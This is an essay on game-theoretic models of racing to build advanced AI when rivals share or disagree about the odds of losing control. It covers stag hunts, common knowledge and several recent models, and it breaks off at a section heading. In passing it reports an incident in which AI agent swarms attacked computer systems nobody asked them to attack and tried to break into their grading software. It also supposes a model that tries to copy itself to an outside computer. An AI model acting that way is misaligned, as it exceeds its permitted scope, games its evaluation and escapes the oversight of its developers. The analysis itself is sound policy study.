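# Racing when rivals disagree about the odds of losing control

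## What must rivals know about each other to hold back?

A race to build very advanced artificial intelligence might have no winner, because the technology could escape its makers' control and harm everyone. Each rival therefore has to judge how likely that disaster is and how likely the other side thinks it is, since a side that sees little danger will probably keep building and a side that sees a great deal might stop. Formal models of the AI race usually leave out the other side's view by giving all the players one shared estimate of the risk.

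At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs its competitor Anthropic, both said they would welcome a slower pace, but their companies went on building. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei thought it very hard to get an enforceable agreement in which "they slow down and we slow down", although in the conversation the World Economic Forum published, he also said that people could address the risk by working together.

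In a simple case with two rivals, each has privately concluded that the danger is grave and would stop if it were sure the other had concluded the same. Neither is sure, so both carry on, and each may well take the other's progress as a sign that the other is not afraid.

### The rivals and the danger

By late 2026 the rivals are two states and a handful of companies. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", but that month the United States and China also opened a channel for talks on the technology's risks and benefits, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The two presidents met again in November, in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description of an agreement to keep humans involved in military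 decisions that use AI. Bessent also wanted American labs to keep their lead and defended limits on China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic and OpenAI announced slowdowns in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's leaders now want the labs to agree on limits, with safeguards before each step up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours slowing down but calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Most of these people want to slow down rather than stop, so "pause" is best read as any real holding back, and "race" as building the most advanced AI as fast as possible.

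Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can correct or stop it, with catastrophic harm to all sides. In misuse, by contrast, the system does what an attacker wants. The nearest thing to a real example of loss of control is the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" described in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software that was grading them. The incident injured nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Opinions vary widely on the odds of something much worse. One senior safety researcher at Anthropic gave a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans over the next decade, while analysts interviewed by ABC News disagreed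 about how likely such a catastrophe is.

A side's risk estimate, or q, is the probability it gives to loss of control if somebody builds advanced AI. Amodei objects to treating the chance of disaster as fixed, because it depends on how carefully people build AI. That seems right, but each side still needs to estimate q, and to do so it has to guess how careful its own engineers and its rival's will be. The two sides may disagree about that as well.

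### Two games with the same four outcomes

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A game lists the players, their possible choices, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that shows how much a player values the result. If two sides can each race or pause, there are four combinations. In the tables below, 3 is a side's best outcome and 0 its worst, and Side A's payoff comes first.

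Suppose that each side would most like to race while the other pauses, and so collect the prize alone.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had paused. Racing by both sides is also the only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices in which neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. It is usually told as a story about two suspects whom the police question separately, each of whom does better by betraying the other.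 Promises to pause are little use in this game, because a side that believed its rival's promise would gain by breaking its own.

If both sides fear loss of control enough to prefer a joint pause to winning alone, each side's top two payoffs swap and the rest of the table stays the same.

| Stag hunt | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

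A does best to pause if B pauses and to race if B races, so both pausing and both racing are equilibria. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together but can catch only a hare alone. A believable promise to pause helps a lot in this game, because a side that expects its rival to pause has no reason to race.

What the executives said at Davos fits a stag hunt at least as well as the prisoner's dilemma Transformer described. Players in either game would sign a binding pause, so Hassabis's answer doesn't show which game he is in. To find out, we would need to know whether he would stop if he were certain that everyone else had stopped and that nobody could catch him carrying on.

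Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a stag hunt. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers. Two countries on the same programme have even chances of arriving first, but a cautious country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, x. So a country that accelerates while its rival does not gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. With made-up values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2 and a stag hunt if it is above 2.

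In this model, no country wants to hold back alone, however large c is. Once its rival accelerates, the danger exists whether or not the country joins in, so holding back only gives up a fair chance at the prize. This result assumes that two countries accelerating are no more dangerous than one, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues say could be changed. If the second racer adds enough danger, holding back alone can make sense.

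### Three situations that are easy to confuse

In the same model, both countries have the same information and perceive the same risk. Real rivals may differ on both. Each side has a danger threshold, the estimated risk above which it would rather pause than race if it were sure its rival would pause. A side whose estimate is below its threshold will rank the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, while a side whose estimate is above it will rank them as in the stag hunt. The result then depends on each side's estimate and on whether the other side knows it.

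*The sides agree on the risk, and know that they agree.* If both estimates are high, a joint pause is possible, though both might still race out of mistrust. If both are low, they race, and each is right about the other's estimate.

*They disagree, and know it.* Suppose A is alarmed and B is not. B races whatever A does. A expects this and races too, because pausing alone would bring it the worst outcome in the table. They end up racing even though only B wanted to and neither misunderstood the other.

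*Neither knows what the other thinks.* Both may in fact be alarmed and want to stop, just as when they agree that the risk is high. But each knows its rival may be unworried, and will race if that seems likely enough. Because this race comes from ignorance about the other side, better information about the technology alone might do nothing to end it.

It is hard to say which of these describes Washington and Beijing. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The speeches suggest an open disagreement in which China is more worried, but summit speeches are weak evidence of what a government believes. Xi may have merely wanted the United States to slow down, and Trump may have been privately worried but unwilling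 to look hesitant.

### Different evidence or different starting points

Two sides can arrive at different estimates for two quite separate reasons.

One reason rivals may disagree about the odds of losing control is private information, meaning evidence that only one of them has seen. Suppose a company finds in its test records that a model has repeatedly tried to copy itself to an outside computer, and tells nobody. The company's estimate of the odds goes up, while its rival's stays the same. If the company shared the records and the rival believed them, the gap between their estimates should shrink.

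The other reason is differing priors. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before looking at the evidence, and people with different priors can study the same evidence and still disagree. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, for example, a reader who already thinks that capable systems tend to slip out of control might see an early case of it, while a reader who thinks that engineers fix the faults in new technologies might see a fault that did little harm. Amodei expects the second reading, and warns that it would be easy to dismiss the incident because the damage was so small, or as the failure of a single company. Both readers have already seen the same report, so sharing it again will not resolve their disagreement.

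Abraham and colleagues distinguish these causes in their list of what their model leaves out. "Incomplete information" covers countries that know different things, and "differing perceptions" covers countries that interpret the same information differently. The two can look identical to a rival, which sees only a government that does not seem worried.

### When both sides know and still race

A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone involved knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If E(X) means "everyone knows X", then mutual knowledge of X is E(X), while common knowledge requires E(X), E(E(X)), and every further level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of the idea in his 1969 book *Convention*. The economist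 Robert Aumann independently gave another definition in 1976. He is often credited with the first finite way of generating the endless series, although Morris Friedell had found one earlier.

The extra levels change what people do. Suppose two climbers, Anna and Ben, are racing each other to a summit across a snow slope. The snow has a crack in it, and an avalanche would catch them both because the way down runs below the slope. Each would give up the summit if the other did too, but neither will turn back alone, because that would leave the danger unchanged and let the other win.

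Anna finds the upper end of the crack and Ben finds the lower end, so both know about it. But each assumes the other has missed it and will press on, so each presses on too. Now suppose each later finds the other's bootprints beside the crack. Each then knows that the other knows about it. Anna can turn round in plain view, confident that Ben will be glad to follow her down.

The second level was enough only because Ben could watch Anna turn. If a ridge hides them from each other, a doubt comes back. Anna knows that Ben has seen the crack, but she does not know that he has found her bootprints. If he has not, he may expect her to go on, and then he will go on too. Settling that doubt would only raise a similar one a level higher. Had Anna shouted "There's a crack!" while they were still in earshot and in sight of each other, she would have settled the doubts at every level at once. Rival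 AI developers mostly cannot see what the others are doing, which is one reason Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside each company, where they could check whether it is keeping its commitments.

An announcement can matter even if it tells nobody a new fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an old puzzle about diners at a barbecue. In a version with only two diners, both have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own, so both know that at least one face is messy. The cook says this aloud, then rings a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped their face. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then reasons, "If my face were clean, the other diner would have known that their own was messy and wiped it at the first ring." Both wipe their faces at the second ring. They could not have started this reasoning without the cook's announcement.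 An event like this, which all sides see and see each other seeing, is a public signal.

But common knowledge does not guarantee restraint. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. The one whose corn ripens later expects that her neighbour will have no reason to return the favour once his crop is in, so she refuses to help, and both lose corn. The bargain fails because they understand each other perfectly. Two rivals who both know that each would most like to race alone are in the same position. What people hold in common may also be false, which is why Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate. Two governments could share a mistaken confidence that the danger is small.

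Even if two rivals both correctly believed the danger was grave, they would still be in a stag hunt, where both holding back and both racing are equilibria. To hold back, each must also expect the other to act on that belief. Abraham and colleagues call for common knowledge of the risks and for ways to verify what each side is doing, because in every game they analyse, a country that believes its rival will accelerate wants to accelerate too.

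Nuclear deterrence is the usual comparison because the United States and the Soviet Union held back from war despite distrusting each other. Each expected war to be ruinous and had good reason to think the other did too. Nobody has yet seen a loss of control over AI on that scale, so AI rivals have much less evidence of what the other side fears.

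## When does an agreed estimate of the danger stop a race?

Suppose two rivals estimate the same chance of losing control, and each knows the other's estimate. How high must that chance be before they stop? Recent models seem to contradict each other. In most of them, a bad enough disaster makes a joint pause stable, but in one, the size of the disaster does not affect the decision to go ahead. A small game, simple enough to check by hand, helps explain why the models differ.

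### A race in four payoffs

Two sides, A and B, each choose once whether to race or pause, without seeing the other's choice. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If one races alone, it loses control with probability q, and each side loses D in the disaster. Otherwise it wins a prize worth W, and the other side loses the same amount. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss of W cancel out in expectation, leaving only the expected loss from disaster. These are A's payoffs, and B's mirror them.

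| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| **A races** | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

If A is sure that B will pause, it compares 0 from pausing with (1 − q)W − qD from racing. Pausing is better when qD > (1 − q)W, or q > W/(W + D). That fraction is the danger threshold, q*, and it depends only on the ratio of D to W. The threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 1% if a disaster is 99 times as bad.

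Let W = 1 and D = 9, so a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is then 10%. Here is what A can expect on either side of it.

| Outcome | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A races, B pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| A pauses, B races | −1.40 | −2.60 |

If both sides put the danger, q, at 5%, A does best by racing alone and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, while at 20% A does best in a joint pause and the game is a stag hunt. In both cases, if its rival races, A prefers racing to sitting out by a margin of (1 − q)W, which is 0.95 at 5% and 0.80 at 20%. So even when both sides agree on 20%, a joint pause depends on each trusting the other to pause.

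How much it hurts to lose the race does not affect the threshold. Politicians who want to race often dwell on how terrible a rival's victory would be. In this game that fear gives a side a stronger reason to race if it expects its rival to race, but no reason to break a pause that it trusts. (If losing hurt much less than winning helped, and q were tiny, both sides might actually prefer a joint race to a joint pause, and there would be no dilemma to solve.)

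Nobody can measure W or D, so two governments that agreed on q could still have different thresholds. A leader who thought that winning would secure the country for centuries might put W close to D, and then even a 40% chance of disaster would not be enough to make that leader stop racing.

### If somebody always wins

In the four-payoff game, a joint pause means nobody builds the technology. Abraham and colleagues instead assume that one country reaches AGI in any case, so accelerating alone improves a country's odds of coming first but doesn't guarantee it. Their game is a stag hunt when the shared harm, c, is larger than the gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B).

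With the numbers used here, winning is worth 2 more than losing, and the expected harm is 9q. If a cautious country's chance of winning, x, is again 0.25, accelerating gains it 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the danger threshold is 0.5/9, or about 5.6%, instead of 10%. A joint slowdown becomes stable at a lower level of danger when cutting corners gives a side less of a head start.

In another version of the same model, the countries' choices play out over many rounds until AGI arrives, and both countries earn ordinary returns from their existing AI in the meantime. If accelerating alone brings a net gain of 1 when AGI arrives, a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. But over many rounds, with a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each, a country committed to one pace will still hold back if the slower pace earns it at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50%, the slower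 pace has to earn it at least 1 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI is near, even if everyone's estimate of the danger is the same.

If two countries can react to each other, each can also hold back for as long as the other does and accelerate for good after the first breach. This threat works if AGI is far enough off and if both countries earn more in the meantime by holding back together than by accelerating together. The second condition may be hard to meet in a market where customers want the best model. Each country must also be able to detect a breach.

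*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to examine when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. One state starts ahead of the other, and here too one of them always wins. A state that "pauses" puts safety first, and if it wins it causes no disaster. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins it has a 15% chance of losing control. A safe win is worth 1, and each state loses C if there is a disaster. The table below uses the harshest version, in which losing to a rival that wins safely is worth nothing.

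They find four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, there are two equilibria, as in a stag hunt: either both states pause or both race. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the other races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. When the outcome of the race is fairly predictable (their uncertainty parameter, σ, is 0.1), their formulas give the following boundaries.

| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
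|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.2 (leader wins 88% of the time if both make the same choice) | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The leader would probably win without racing, so racing would add a lot of danger for a small gain. The state behind will probably lose unless it cuts corners, so the possible disaster has to be worse to deter it. In the middle range of the second row, the two states agree completely about the danger and still choose differently. So if China is behind, its decision to race would not show that it thinks the danger is small.

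The disaster in the four-payoff game has a cost of 4 on this scale, because it is 8 worse than losing, four times the difference of 2 between winning and losing. With no gap, that puts the states in Trust. This fits the simple game, where a risk of 15% is above the 10% threshold and produces a stag hunt. With a gap of 0.2, the same cost makes both states pause. The leader pauses whatever the other does, because it can prevent the disaster by staying careful and winning, which is not possible in the four-payoff game.

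Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, but it is a judgement call. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on this scale, while median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. With no gap, lowering the risk from racing to 5% would raise the cost needed for a stable joint pause from 1.6 to 2.9. Doubling σ would lower it to about 0.8. They present σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formulas, so σ actually makes the winner harder to predict.

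### When a bigger disaster deters nobody

In all of these games, raising the cost of a disaster sooner or later makes a joint pause stable. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the opposite conclusion. Two rivals are close to having AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it or let the other do so first. The one that deploys, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins V. Otherwise there is a disaster, which costs both of them D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

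- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares them. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Suppose that π is 80%, V is 1, I is 0.1 and D is 9. The leader expects −1.1 and the follower −1.8, so each rival would rather lead. If D is 99, they expect −19.1 and −19.8. Both are far worse off, but leading is still better by 0.7.

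Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which rivals deploy despite an expected loss. This region widens as the disaster gets worse. When the disaster's severity, D, rises from 9 to 99, the prize needed to justify deploying on its own merits rises from about 2.4 to about 24.9, but the prize needed to make leading better than following stays at 0.125.

Nuclear deterrence works the other way in this analysis. A state considering a nuclear first strike must reckon with its enemy's ability to retaliate after absorbing the attack, known as a second strike. If the state holds its fire, peace continues, which Tan values at about 0. The state therefore compares πV − (1 − π)D − I with 0, where π is now the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. It strikes only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. This threshold rises with D, so a more destructive war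 makes a first strike less attractive.

This formula is the same as the one for deploying AGI on its own merits when the winner takes everything. The cases differ only in that a side that waits gets peace in the nuclear case, while in Tan's AI race it gets the rival's AGI, which is as likely to cause disaster as its own.

The four-payoff game contains both cases. If B races, A gets −qD by racing and −(1 − q)W − qD by pausing. Because qD is in both payoffs, it doesn't affect A's choice. If B pauses, qD appears only in A's payoff from racing, and it can outweigh the prize. Tan's result comes from the case where the rival races, and the danger threshold comes from the case where it pauses. The algebra is right in both, so the disagreement is about what a side should expect its rival to do.

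Tan explains the contrast with Abraham and colleagues in much the same way. They model countries that can still choose whether to start racing, while Tan models a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. But even a race under way can stop, because everywhere in the suicide region the leader expects a loss from deploying. A side that was sure its rival would wait would therefore prefer to wait too, for a payoff of roughly 0. Competition "forces" the two to deploy only if each expects the other to go first. This looks like a stag hunt, in which both sides deploying is the bad equilibrium and both waiting is the good one.

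Tan does allow for AGI becoming safer with time. The chance of a safe system is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate at which that research succeeds. If λ were 0.5 a year, the chance would be 39% after one year and 78% after three. Two sides that wait together get the full benefit, but a side that waits alone gets none, because its rival deploys at today's odds.

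Whether an accident would slow the race depends on the same question. Tan expects that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would do little to slow it, because it would only raise each side's estimate of D. That follows if each is certain that the other will press on. But suppose that two rivals put the risk at 5%, and an accident convinces both that a full disaster would mean a loss of 99 rather than 9. The danger threshold then falls from 10% to 1%, below their estimate of the risk, and their prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. They might still race, but they could now keep to a pause that would previously have collapsed.

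Tan's remedies make the two payoffs less alike. A penalty on the leader alone does not cancel out. It would have to be 2D to make the leader weigh the harm to both sides, and Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much money in advance. A treaty could instead promise the follower a share of the prize. With the numbers above and D at 9, that share would have to be about 49%.

### Does it help if only one side stops?

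Tan's result also requires that a second racer add no danger. The four-payoff game and the model by Abraham and colleagues both assume this. Conitzer (2026) drops the assumption in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 and imposes an expected harm of r on both players.

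If the harms from each player's start are added together, a player who starts changes its own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other does. When r is 1/4, both start and both are better off than if neither had. When r is 3/4, both start and both are worse off than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When r is 3/2, neither starts, because starting would hurt even the player who did it. No value of r gives a stag hunt, because a player's best choice never depends on what the other does.

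If the harms do not add together at all, an r of 3/2 does give a stag hunt. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one lit candle will burn the whole house down, so a neighbour who sees a candle next door may as well light one too. Conitzer finds it odd that both would end up lighting candles, since the natural starting point is a dark house, and suggests that habit might explain it. The neighbours used to light tiny, harmless candles, and each still expects the other to light one now that the shops sell only big ones.

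Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two extremes. In the four-payoff game, A's best choice then depends on how much its entry raises the risk. If q = 20% and B races, A gets −2.6 by staying out and −1.8 by joining, provided the risk stays at 20%. Each percentage point that A's entry adds to the risk lowers its payoff from joining by 0.09, so A does better to stay out if its entry adds more than 8.9 points, taking the risk above about 29%.

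If the risks are independent, two projects that each have a 20% chance of causing a disaster have a 36% chance between them. Pausing is then the better choice whatever the rival does once q, each project's chance of causing a disaster, is above W/D, or 11.1%. The situation is a stag hunt only when q is between 10% and 11.1%, and above that neither side needs to trust the other in order to pause. If both projects would fail for the same reason, such as nobody knowing how to control these systems, a second project adds almost no risk to the first, and a pause depends on trust however high q is.

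Rivals need some view of why a disaster would happen, as well as agreement on how likely it is. Their risks are more independent if the cause would be careless engineering, and more correlated if it would be a problem that no engineer can solve. The models treat the degree of correlation as fixed, but two governments might disagree about it too.

Competition can also create the danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it comes. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that the catastrophe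 would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

This is close to Tan's suicide region, but the paper is more hopeful about what one firm can do. A firm that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. Unlike many of the industry's critics, the paper also suggests that a company that asks for regulation while spending billions on AI may be sincere, because a common rule would relieve it of the pressure to cut corners.

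If racing itself raises the risk, the four payoffs can produce a third kind of game. Suppose the risk is 5% if one side builds alone but 20% in a hurried race between two. Each side would then race if its rival paused, for a payoff of 0.5. If its rival raced, it would stay out, because staying out would give it −1.4 and joining in would give it −1.8. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but their assumption about the second racer rules this case out.

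Even a joint pause makes people safer only if they learn something from it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a capable model in use, which builds up each month, from the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, which builds up with each step. A slower pace gives safety researchers more time before each step, but it also means more months with dangerous models in use. If all the danger came from models in use and was the same at every level of capability, a slower pace would only add exposure.

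In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge matters far more. Three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a shared limit on their research, they would take 69 months, and the risk would be about 4%. A lab that adopts the limit alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, since the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and Gan sets the strength of the competition so that the labs race at the assumed speed.

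Gan applies the model to the accord that six leading AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they go. The audits could lower the risk somewhat, but each company would still gain as much as before by speeding up.

### A leader who can afford to wait

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that, like real companies, can change speed as they go. Each can choose any speed at any moment, from 0, a full pause, to 1, a flat-out race. Safety research advances at a constant speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. When it is, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time that a disaster will permanently end their profits. The hazard may grow as the gap widens. "Pacing" means keeping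 level with safety research.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the changing hazard of a race as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the changing one. They find three regions. The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In numbers | What the firms can settle into |
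|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two cut-offs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing; a race by both firms is no longer an equilibrium |

In the lowest region, both firms make more money if they both race than if they both slow down, even after allowing for the chance of disaster, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as a cost, so a race that benefits both firms could still be very bad for everyone else. The middle region resembles a stag hunt. In the top region, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival never does.

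The leading firm can benefit from stopping first because the danger depends only on the firm in front. If the leader stops, safety research can catch up, and the other firm adds no danger while it closes the gap. The leader gives up its lead, but it controls the risk in a way that neither side does in the four-payoff game. This is perhaps the best reason in any of these models for a leading firm to slow down first.

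An agreed estimate of the danger stops a race only under certain conditions. If safety research is far behind, waiting for it would take too long, and the leader races on. Even when the danger is the same, the leader's choice can also depend on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In one example from the middle region, the leader is exactly level with safety research and the follower is a little way behind. If the follower will pace once it has drawn level, the leader slows down. If the follower will race for ever, the leader races at once, because racing is worth 0.3448 to it and slowing down is worth 0.3396.

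Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cut-offs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. The effective hazard also falls, since the frontier pulls ahead more slowly, but Fudenberg and Koh show that the drop in the cut-offs has the stronger effect. Patience also makes pacing easier to sustain, because the worst of the danger comes late in a race and an impatient firm gives it little weight.

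Secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks the slowdown can then race unseen for the whole lag and gain a permanent lead before its rival finds out. If the effective hazard is low, the firms cannot sustain the slowdown at any lag, and if it is high enough, they can sustain it at every lag. In between, they can sustain it only if the lag is short.

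The longest lag that still allows pacing can be very short. Using the numbers in the table, a discount rate of 3, and a hazard that is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety research, it is about 0.09 units of time with a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 with a hazard of 0.9. Firms that see more danger can therefore keep pacing despite more secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could shorten the lag by tracking what companies have built but not released.

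### One estimate for everyone

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms may not see each other's latest AI systems, but both know exactly how dangerous it is to be a given distance ahead of safety research, and each knows that the other knows. The other models differ on whether a pause by one side helps and on what a side should expect from its rival, but their main versions also assume that the danger is common knowledge.

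The 10% threshold, too, depends on both sides agreeing about the risk. When both put it at 20%, A can work out that B would prefer a joint pause by using its own estimate to calculate B's payoffs. If B's estimate were really 5%, A would wrongly conclude that B preferred a joint pause, and B would race against a rival that had paused.

Roussel and colleagues, like Abraham and colleagues, leave it to future work to study differing perceptions of the danger. They expect that different beliefs about how much damage a disaster would do, and how much each state can learn about the other's beliefs, would affect whether a moratorium is rational. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh write about firms that doubt each other's rationality.

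## What if the two sides openly disagree about the danger?

Suppose Side A puts the chance of losing control at 2%, Side B puts it at 30%, and each knows the other's figure. The prize is still worth 1 and a disaster is still a loss of 9, so the danger threshold is still 10%. A's estimate is below the threshold and B's is above it. Each side works out its payoffs from its own estimate.

| | B pauses | B races |
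|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −1.16, −2.00 |
| **A races** | 0.80, −3.40 | −0.18, −2.70 |

If B pauses, A gets 0.80 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B races, A gets −0.18 by racing and −1.16 by pausing. So A races whatever B does. B would much prefer a joint pause, since even racing alone would leave it 2 worse off, but it can work out that A will race. B then gets −3.40 by pausing and −2.70 by racing, so it races too.

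B races even though it puts the chance of disaster at 30%, because staying out would not remove the danger. Both sides would have preferred a joint pause, A by 0.18 and B by 2.70.

This would not change if B were more alarmed. If B put the risk at 60%, it would still do 0.40 better by joining a race that A had started than by staying out. At 30%, B would stay out only if its own entry raised the total risk above about 38%, which would happen if the two projects' risks were independent.

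A wide disagreement can also be harmless. If the estimates are 15% and 40%, the first side would lose 0.50 by racing alone and the second would lose 3.00, so they are in a stag hunt, just as if they had agreed. But if the estimates are 9% and 11%, the first side would gain 0.10 by breaking a pause, so a gap of two percentage points is enough to start a race. Disagreement matters when one estimate is below the threshold and the other is above it. Negotiators stuck between 15% and 40% could leave the question open and proceed with the treaty. Persuading B to accept A's figure of 2% would end the disagreement, but the two sides would still race.

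### When each side trusts only its own engineers

So far, each side has had a single estimate of the danger, regardless of who builds the AI. Rivals may instead believe that their own AI is safer. Suppose each side thinks its own system has a 5% chance of causing disaster and the other's has a 40% chance.

- Building alone is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, which is better than the 0 from a joint pause.
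- Pausing while the rival builds is worth −0.60 − 3.60 = −4.20.
- If both race, each has an even chance of coming first, and only the winner's system matters, a side expects the average of those two figures, or −1.85.

Each side does better by racing whether or not the other races, so both race, although each puts the overall chance of disaster at 22.5%. Fear of the rival's system strengthens the incentive to race. Joining a race is better than sitting it out by 2.35 here, compared with 0.95 when both sides put the risk at 5% for everybody. Whether a pause would hold depends only on how risky each side thinks its own system is. If that estimate rose from 5% to 15%, building alone would be worth −0.50, and neither side would want to break a pause it trusted, however dangerous it thought the other's system was.

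Tan calls this situation the "Savior's Trap". In Tan's main model, the cost of a disaster doesn't affect the choice between deploying first and letting the rival do so. But if a side thinks its own system is safer, the cost gives it an extra reason to deploy first, a "saviour premium" equal to the cost of the disaster times the difference in safety. With the numbers above, the premium is 9 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 3.15, so a side would want to deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. A worse disaster makes each side keener to go first. If the cost were 99, the premium would be about 35.

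Tan's examples are the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman has defended OpenAI's work partly as a hedge against authoritarian AI, but that argument is mainly about who should hold power, so it concerns the size of the prize more than the risk. All three also had commercial reasons for saying these things.

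Governments hear the same argument. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should race to build a lead so that it could use part of that lead to work on safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that he assumed Washington would want to use the lead that way, and that the Trump administration has shown little sign of this.

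### When the least cautious actor decides

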